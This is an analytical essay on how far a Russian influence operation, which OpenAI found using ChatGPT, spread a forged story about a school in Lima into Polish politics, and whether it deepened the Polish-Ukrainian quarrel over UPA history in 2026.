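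OpenAI concluded from its 30 cases that operations that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is probably true, but measuring reach by category will show that media placement works, because an operation that mainstream media amplify is automatically rated at least category four. Counting actual readers would be a better test.

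OpenAI's "first" also needs care, because the company can rate only the operations it catches using its models. Corbyn's press conference took place three years before ChatGPT existed, so Dark Clark was not the first operation to get a politician talking. It may not even have been the first among OpenAI's own cases, because investigators without the operators' internal reports could easily miss something like a Polish politician's remark about a school in Peru. Dark Clark was not the only operation whose operators wrote work reports with ChatGPT, but those reports probably made the Polish connection much easier to find.

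### Why investigators use it anyway

To find out whether the Lima story changed anyone's opinion, researchers would have had to survey Poles before and after Myśl Polska published it, and ask which of them had seen it. Nobody in Poland knew about the operation in the summer of 2026, so nobody had a reason to run such a survey. Investigators often face this problem, and a rough measure of how far a story spread is much better than relying on the operators' own claims about what they achieved.

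In an earlier case, OpenAI found material resembling sales brochures, with boasts about using machine learning to identify influential voices online. But the network's accounts had gained no significant engagement from real people. Someone rating that network on Nimmo's scale could disregard the brochures and check whether real people had shared its posts.

The scale also draws attention to the people who can help an operation most. Nimmo argued that journalists, policymakers and celebrities need to know that operators may target them, because they can carry a story to audiences the operators could never reach. In the Lima case, two Peruvian newspapers, a Polish weekly and an MEP were responsible for nearly all of the story's spread after the forged email. A rating is most useful when the investigator also names the person whose actions led to it, since "Category Five, because one far-right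 MEP responded" is much harder to misread than the number alone.

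## How much of the tension can be put down to the fake

OpenAI claims that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" tensions between Ukrainians and Poles, and the two halves of that claim need different evidence. The first is easy to accept. Piskorski could turn a lesson in Lima into an accusation against Zelensky only because his readers already associated Bandera with Volhynia and had spent five weeks arguing about the UPA. Most readers will probably take "fed into" to mean that the fake made relations between the two countries worse than they would otherwise have been, and there is very little evidence of that. The phrase might mean only that the fake added one more hostile article and one more hostile remark to a quarrel that already contained a great many, but in that sense anyone who published anything about Bandera that July fed into the tensions.

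### What would count as a cause

To blame a politician's act on a false story, an investigator has to show that the politician knew of the story, acted because of it, and would not have acted the same way without it.

It should be fairly easy to tell who had heard the story, because hardly anyone in Warsaw or Brussels had another reason to mention a school called Romeo Luna Victoria. A Pole who named it in July had almost certainly got it from Piskorski, the Peruvian press or the operators. Motives are harder to establish. A politician's own explanation is some evidence, and so is whether anything else that week would explain what he did. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the story, so the best guides are his earlier conduct and that of similar politicians who never mentioned it.

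The answer depends on how strictly one reads "in the same way". On a strict reading, the fake accounts for every comment on Piskorski's article. But if a politician would have made the same demand a week later about some other incident, the fake changed only the date and the example. In that case, Poland would have ended the summer about as hostile to Ukraine even without the fake.

Even if the fake prompted a remark, that remark could have worsened relations only if voters, officials or Ukrainians heard it and reacted.

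### Braun's call for an entry ban

Braun probably knew the story. Wirtualna Polska says he was commenting on the material that had reached the Polish media, and NPR writes that the Polish report "prompted" his suggestion. Both accounts derive from OpenAI's investigation, so neither independently confirms the other. Judging whether he also spoke because of the story would require his exact words.

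Braun would almost certainly have attacked Bandera's admirers around the Volhynia anniversary even without the forged order about a school in Peru. Two years before the forgery, in a study of Poland's pro-Russian groups, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague (ICCT, 2024) singled him out among the monarchist and ultra-religious politicians of the Confederation for spreading Russian narratives. By July 2026 he had also run for president on an anti-Ukrainian platform and been accused of stealing a Ukrainian flag from a city hall.

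The demand for a ban was not new either. *Old grudges in a new war* (2026), an essay in the Slovak magazine Kapitál, dates the first Polish-Ukrainian dispute over history to 2009, when Poland refused entry to supporters of Bandera. Braun's idea was thus at least 17 years old, and the government had announced a version of it in 2017. A senior official in the president's camp was also proposing something similar that month, so Braun could have got the idea from the newspapers.

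The fake therefore probably prompted Braun's remark but not the opinion behind it. The case for a larger effect would be stronger if Braun had first proposed an entry ban within hours of reading about Lima, or if he had kept using the school as his main example, in speeches or in Parliament, after his first comment. No evidence of either has come to light.

### Ten or fifteen names

In July Bartosz Grodecki, head of the National Security Bureau, which advises President Nawrocki, suggested that Poland could draw up a list of 10 to 15 people to ban for glorifying the UPA and enter them in the Schengen area's shared database. Gazeta.pl's *Szef BBN ostrzega Ukrainę* reports that he was defending Zbigniew Bogucki, the head of Nawrocki's chancellery, whom a non-governmental organisation had put on a list of "enemies of Ukraine".

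Grodecki's suggestion is weak evidence of the Lima story's influence, even though it came in the same month as Piskorski's article and resembled Braun's idea. He had an obvious provocation much closer to home than Peru, and Gazeta.pl's summary of his argument contains nothing about a school. Border guards could also enforce his proposal, unlike Braun's.

It isn't clear whether Grodecki or Braun spoke first. If Grodecki did, Braun may simply have demanded a harsher version of what the president's adviser had proposed, and the Lima school gave him an occasion. If Braun did, Grodecki could in theory have been trying to keep up with him, since Nawrocki and Braun compete for some of the same voters. Even then, the 2017 ban would have been a more natural model for an official in Nawrocki's camp, because a PiS government had imposed it.

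### The Sheremeta ban

Poland did impose an entry ban in October, and its cause is well documented. On 20 October the regional council of Lviv declared 2027 the year of the UPA, of its commander Roman Shukhevych and of Oleh Olzhych, an OUN activist. Sviatoslav Sheremeta, who chairs its culture committee, told the session, "This is our history, our heroes". The next day Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister and deputy prime minister, announced on X that he had signed a request to put Sheremeta on the list of people not welcome in Poland. He later said the ban would last five years and cover the whole Schengen area.

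Sikorski gave his reasons in the same posts. PCh24.pl's *Pomysłodawca roku Szuchewycza trafił na czarną listę* (2026) quotes them from a report by the national news agency, PAP. He said Sheremeta had come up with the idea of a Shukhevych year, and he called Shukhevych a commander who had ordered the expulsion and murder of Poles. He also described Sheremeta as a re-enactor of the Waffen-SS Galizien, a division of Ukrainian volunteers that fought for Germany. Neither Sikorski's quoted posts nor the PAP report mentions Peru.

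Poland had already barred Sheremeta once in a dispute over the same history. Border guards turned him back in November 2017, eight and a half years before the Lima order. According to Gazeta.pl's *Lwowski radny zaskoczony zakazem wjazdu do Polski*, he replied that the plan to honour the OUN and UPA was not directed against Poland. He too looked to Polish-Ukrainian history for an explanation, suggesting that the criticism of him might be connected with the discovery of the graves of Ukrainian civilians at Łasków, in the Lublin region.

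Sikorski acted 13 days after OpenAI published its report, so his ministry could already have read that Russian operators had tried to exploit Bandera's name. If he knew about the report, it did not deter him. He belongs to Tusk's government and has been one of Europe's most outspoken critics of the Kremlin, so Moscow could not easily recruit him to its cause. He could regard Russia as the main enemy and still think that a public official who honours Shukhevych should stay out of Poland.

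Events in October would have been almost the same without Braun's remark, but Sikorski would have had no reason to act without the Lviv council's vote. Braun's call may have had an indirect effect by making entry bans seem normal, so that a moderate minister could impose a narrow one without much controversy. Politicians do sometimes adopt a milder form of what their rivals on the fringe demand, especially with an election a year away. But Grodecki's list had far more authority and would also have made bans seem normal, and the precedent of 2017 would have done so more effectively still.

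Polish institutions responded quickly to the real provocation in Lviv. Within about a day of the vote, Sikorski had requested the ban, and the mayor of Kraków, Łukasz Gibała, was asking his city council to suspend its partnership with Lviv. The Polish embassy in Kyiv also protested, and a Polish deputy minister said he had a promise that there would be no Shukhevych year at the national level. No Polish authority is known to have done anything comparable about the Lima school in the three months between Piskorski's article and OpenAI's report, although the article accused Ukraine's diplomats of promoting Bandera to children.

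### Protests by MEPs

There was anger in the European Parliament that summer too. On 8 July Ewa Zajączkowska-Hernik, elected as an MEP for the Confederation in 2024, tore up a UPA flag. No known evidence connects her protest with the Peruvian story, although the dates would allow a connection, since Piskorski's article had appeared six days earlier. The protest also came six weeks after Zelensky's decree, the day after the college of the Institute of National Remembrance condemned the unit's name, and three days before the anniversary of the massacres. Her target was the UPA, which the decree honoured and which the forged order in Lima did not mention.

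In September 2026 Braun, the only politician known to have responded to the Lima story, destroyed a monument in Poland. He need not have been prompted by the story, since attacks on memorials have long been part of this quarrel. Kapitál recounts that vandals damaged the plaque on Mount Monastyrz, in south-eastern Poland, in 2015 and again in 2020. The plaque commemorates UPA fighters who fell in combat with Soviet security troops. In 2017 Kyiv halted Polish searches for massacre victims, officially because a UPA monument at Hruszowice, near Przemyśl, had been removed.

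These protests are the closest available thing to a comparison group. Zajączkowska-Hernik and Braun came from the same part of Polish politics, and both protested that summer. If politicians like them were protesting without the Peruvian story, the summer would probably not have been much calmer if the story had never appeared.

### How widely Poles took up the story

Neither Wirtualna Polska nor the other accounts of the case name the people who commented along with Braun. They may have been anonymous social media users, minor activists or other politicians. No statement about the school in the Sejm has come to light, nor has any report in a large Polish outlet before October. Small accounts on X or Telegram could have shared the article without leaving much trace, so its audience was probably larger than is known.

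The fake's audience would still have had to be enormous to account for much of the change in Polish opinion. Poland has about 30 million adults, so one percentage point in a national poll represents about 300,000 people. Myśl Polska is a small weekly, and most of its regular readers needed no persuading. The IBRiS poll in which a third of Poles said their attitude to Ukrainians had worsened came out on 2 July, the same day as Piskorski's article, so the pollsters had finished their interviews before Polish readers could see it.

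In a CBOS survey held from 2 to 12 July, a record 46% of Poles called relations bad, and some respondents could have seen the article. But the survey covered 938 people and has a margin of error of about three points, so CBOS could not have detected the effect if the Lima story had turned 100,000 Poles against Ukraine. The polls therefore rule out only a very large effect.

### The campaign over Zelensky's medal

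The proposals to take the Order of the White Eagle from Zelensky are a better place to start looking for Russian influence on the quarrel than Lima. Kapitál reports that they were circulating in the second half of May, before the decree of 26 May, and that Russian and Belarusian propaganda and anti-Ukrainian channels spread them. Małgorzata Zych, a Polish politician who had apologised to Putin in 2023 for calling him a war criminal, made the proposal on 18 May. Paweł Usiądek, a vice-chairman of the far-right National Movement, and the former prime minister Leszek Miller followed.

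The occasion was Ukraine's official funeral for Andriy Melnyk, who had led the OUN's other faction and died in 1964. On 28 May Grzegorz Płaczek, a Confederation politician, wrote to the president's office asking for the withdrawal. Nawrocki took up the idea the next day.

This case concerns the central event of the summer, in the right country and language, and the proposal became policy. But it fails the causal test at much the same point as the Lima story. Zych made the proposal 11 days before Nawrocki's announcement, and Nawrocki is not known to have adopted it until Zelensky had named the unit after the UPA. The funeral and the decree were real Ukrainian decisions that many Poles would have resented without prompting. Propagandists may add a little pressure by repeating a demand that Polish politicians are already making, but it is hard to say how much.

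Kapitál's account also needs some caution, because the essay wrongly names Andriy Yermak as Ukraine's foreign minister and doesn't explain how large a part Russia and Belarus played in spreading the proposals. An investigator would want to know who first made the proposal, how many Poles saw it on Russian or Belarusian channels, and whether Płaczek had seen it there.

### Reactions after OpenAI's report

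By early December, neither the Polish nor the Ukrainian government was known to have commented publicly on the Polish part of Dark Clark, and nor were Ukraine's two main official bodies for countering Russian propaganda, the Center for Countering Disinformation and the Centre for Strategic Communications. The Ukrainian embassy in Lima had addressed the forgery itself in July, denying any part in the school activity. There is no record of a debate, resolution or disciplinary step in the European Parliament over Braun's remark, although the Parliament has set up several special committees on foreign interference since 2020.

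The main Polish response came from civil society. Disinfo Digest published its analysis of the route from Peru to Piskorski and Braun on 22 October, the day after Sikorski announced the Sheremeta ban. The timing probably limited the attention it received, since Poles interested in Ukrainian nationalism had a real Shukhevych year to argue about that week.

Wirtualna Polska followed in November with the headline "Russian operation hit Poland. OpenAI showed evidence" (translated). OpenAI did present evidence that a Russian fake had reached Poland. But "hit" suggests damage, and the only evidence of that in the article's summary is material in the Polish media and comments by Braun and others.

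Coverage elsewhere gave Poland a minor part. The Russian service of Radio Svoboda introduced the operation as an attempt to set Ukraine against Latin America, and BlackSeaNews presented it to Ukrainians as a campaign aimed at schools in Ecuador and Peru. This coverage fairly reflects the operators' main aim, but because of it, many Ukrainians who heard about Dark Clark may never have learned that it was connected to their quarrel with Poland.

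OpenAI's agreement to work with NASK, a Polish state research institute for computer security, could be mistaken for an official response to the report because it was announced 15 days later, on 23 October. But *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement to test advanced AI systems, find their weaknesses and strengthen safeguards, which is different work from tracing Russian influence operations. Companies also usually take longer than two weeks to negotiate such agreements.

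The silence has several possible explanations. OpenAI said it had shared its information with the relevant authorities, without naming them, and security services don't normally announce how they act on such information. A government may also reasonably decide that a public denial would bring the story to far more people than Myśl Polska had. Or officials in Warsaw and Kyiv may have concluded that one article and one remark by a politician who often makes such remarks didn't matter much. The lack of a public reaction is consistent with a small effect, but is weak evidence on its own.

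### Whether small provocations add up

Judging each fake separately may miss their combined effect. If an operation sends out dozens of forgeries and each makes a few thousand people slightly more hostile, the total could matter even if no single forgery changes a government's policy.

Poland has had other provocations of this kind. During the 2025 presidential campaign, Bydgoszcz received what looked like an official request from Ukrainian House, a large organisation of Ukrainians in Poland, to organise a rally for the liberal candidate Rafał Trzaskowski. Gliwice, Częstochowa, Poznań and Rzeszów received similar emails. According to the Odessa Journal, the emails came from an address that closely resembled the organisation's real one, and contained spelling mistakes and stray Russian words. Ukrainian House said it had sent no such requests and stayed out of Polish party politics. Two weeks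 later, a local activist associated with Braun, who was also running for president, claimed on social media that Ukrainian House was collecting donations.

The method closely resembles the one used in Lima. In both cases, public officials received a forged request in the name of a real institution, sent from a deceptive address. The resemblance suggests that the Lima fake reached a country where people had already been trying to make Ukrainians look like meddlers. It doesn't establish a common author, because the trick is easy and old, and the Russian words are weak evidence of who wrote the emails.

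The pattern goes back to at least 2017. In January of that year, someone blew up the memorial at Huta Pieniacka, in western Ukraine, to Poles massacred there in 1944. The next month, *Weaponizing History* (McLaughlin, 2017) reported that both Poland and Ukraine accused Moscow of using their wartime past to stir up suspicion between them. On 12 July 2026, *How Putin is exploiting Poland and Ukraine's oldest wound* (Stradner and Panchokha, 2026) similarly argued that Russia was exploiting the rift to weaken support for Kyiv. It appeared three months before OpenAI's report, so its conclusion did not depend on Dark Clark.

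The argument is plausible, but it can easily become impossible to refute. If a fake with no visible effect still counts as part of a harmful total, no result could show that the total was small. Supporters of the argument would need to measure the whole campaign, for example by comparing Poles who saw many such stories with otherwise similar Poles who saw few, or by counting how often politicians repeated claims that began as forgeries. For Lima, that count so far includes one politician, and he may not have repeated the claim about the school. The fake could add to such a total only through people who saw it, and probably few people in Poland did.

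### Whether blaming Moscow dismisses the grievance

Blaming Russia for the quarrel also causes problems. Poles had real reasons to object to the honours that Ukraine's president, and later an elected council in Lviv, gave the UPA. Someone whose grandparents died in Volhynia can object without being a dupe of the Kremlin. If Ukrainian officials or Polish liberals respond to that person by talking about Russian operators, they avoid the question of what the UPA did, and they will probably sound as if they have no better answer.

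Polish politicians also sharpened the dispute a good deal without Russian help. Kapitál describes how PiS radicalised its politics of memory after 2015, promoted stories of national heroism and suffering, and brought the Institute of National Remembrance under political control. In September Voxeurop's *The information war* attributed the growing hostility towards refugees from Ukraine to both the political use of historical memory and disinformation campaigns. That seems right, though it doesn't establish how much each contributed. In the quarrel of 2026, the acts with the clearest consequences were Zelensky's decree, Nawrocki's withdrawal of the order and the Lviv council's vote, and known politicians took responsibility for all three.

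Exaggerating Russia's power also helps the operators. Commentators who blame the operation for the state of Polish-Ukrainian relations confirm the operators' boasts to their superiors, and may help the operators get money for the next forgery.

The grievance over Volhynia is real, but that does not make every story that appeals to it true. Poles who care about Volhynia were entitled to know about the forgery, and they could have dropped the story without giving up their objections to the UPA. Ukrainian officials could have exposed the forgery in Polish, as their embassy had already helped to do in Spanish, while still answering for the decree.
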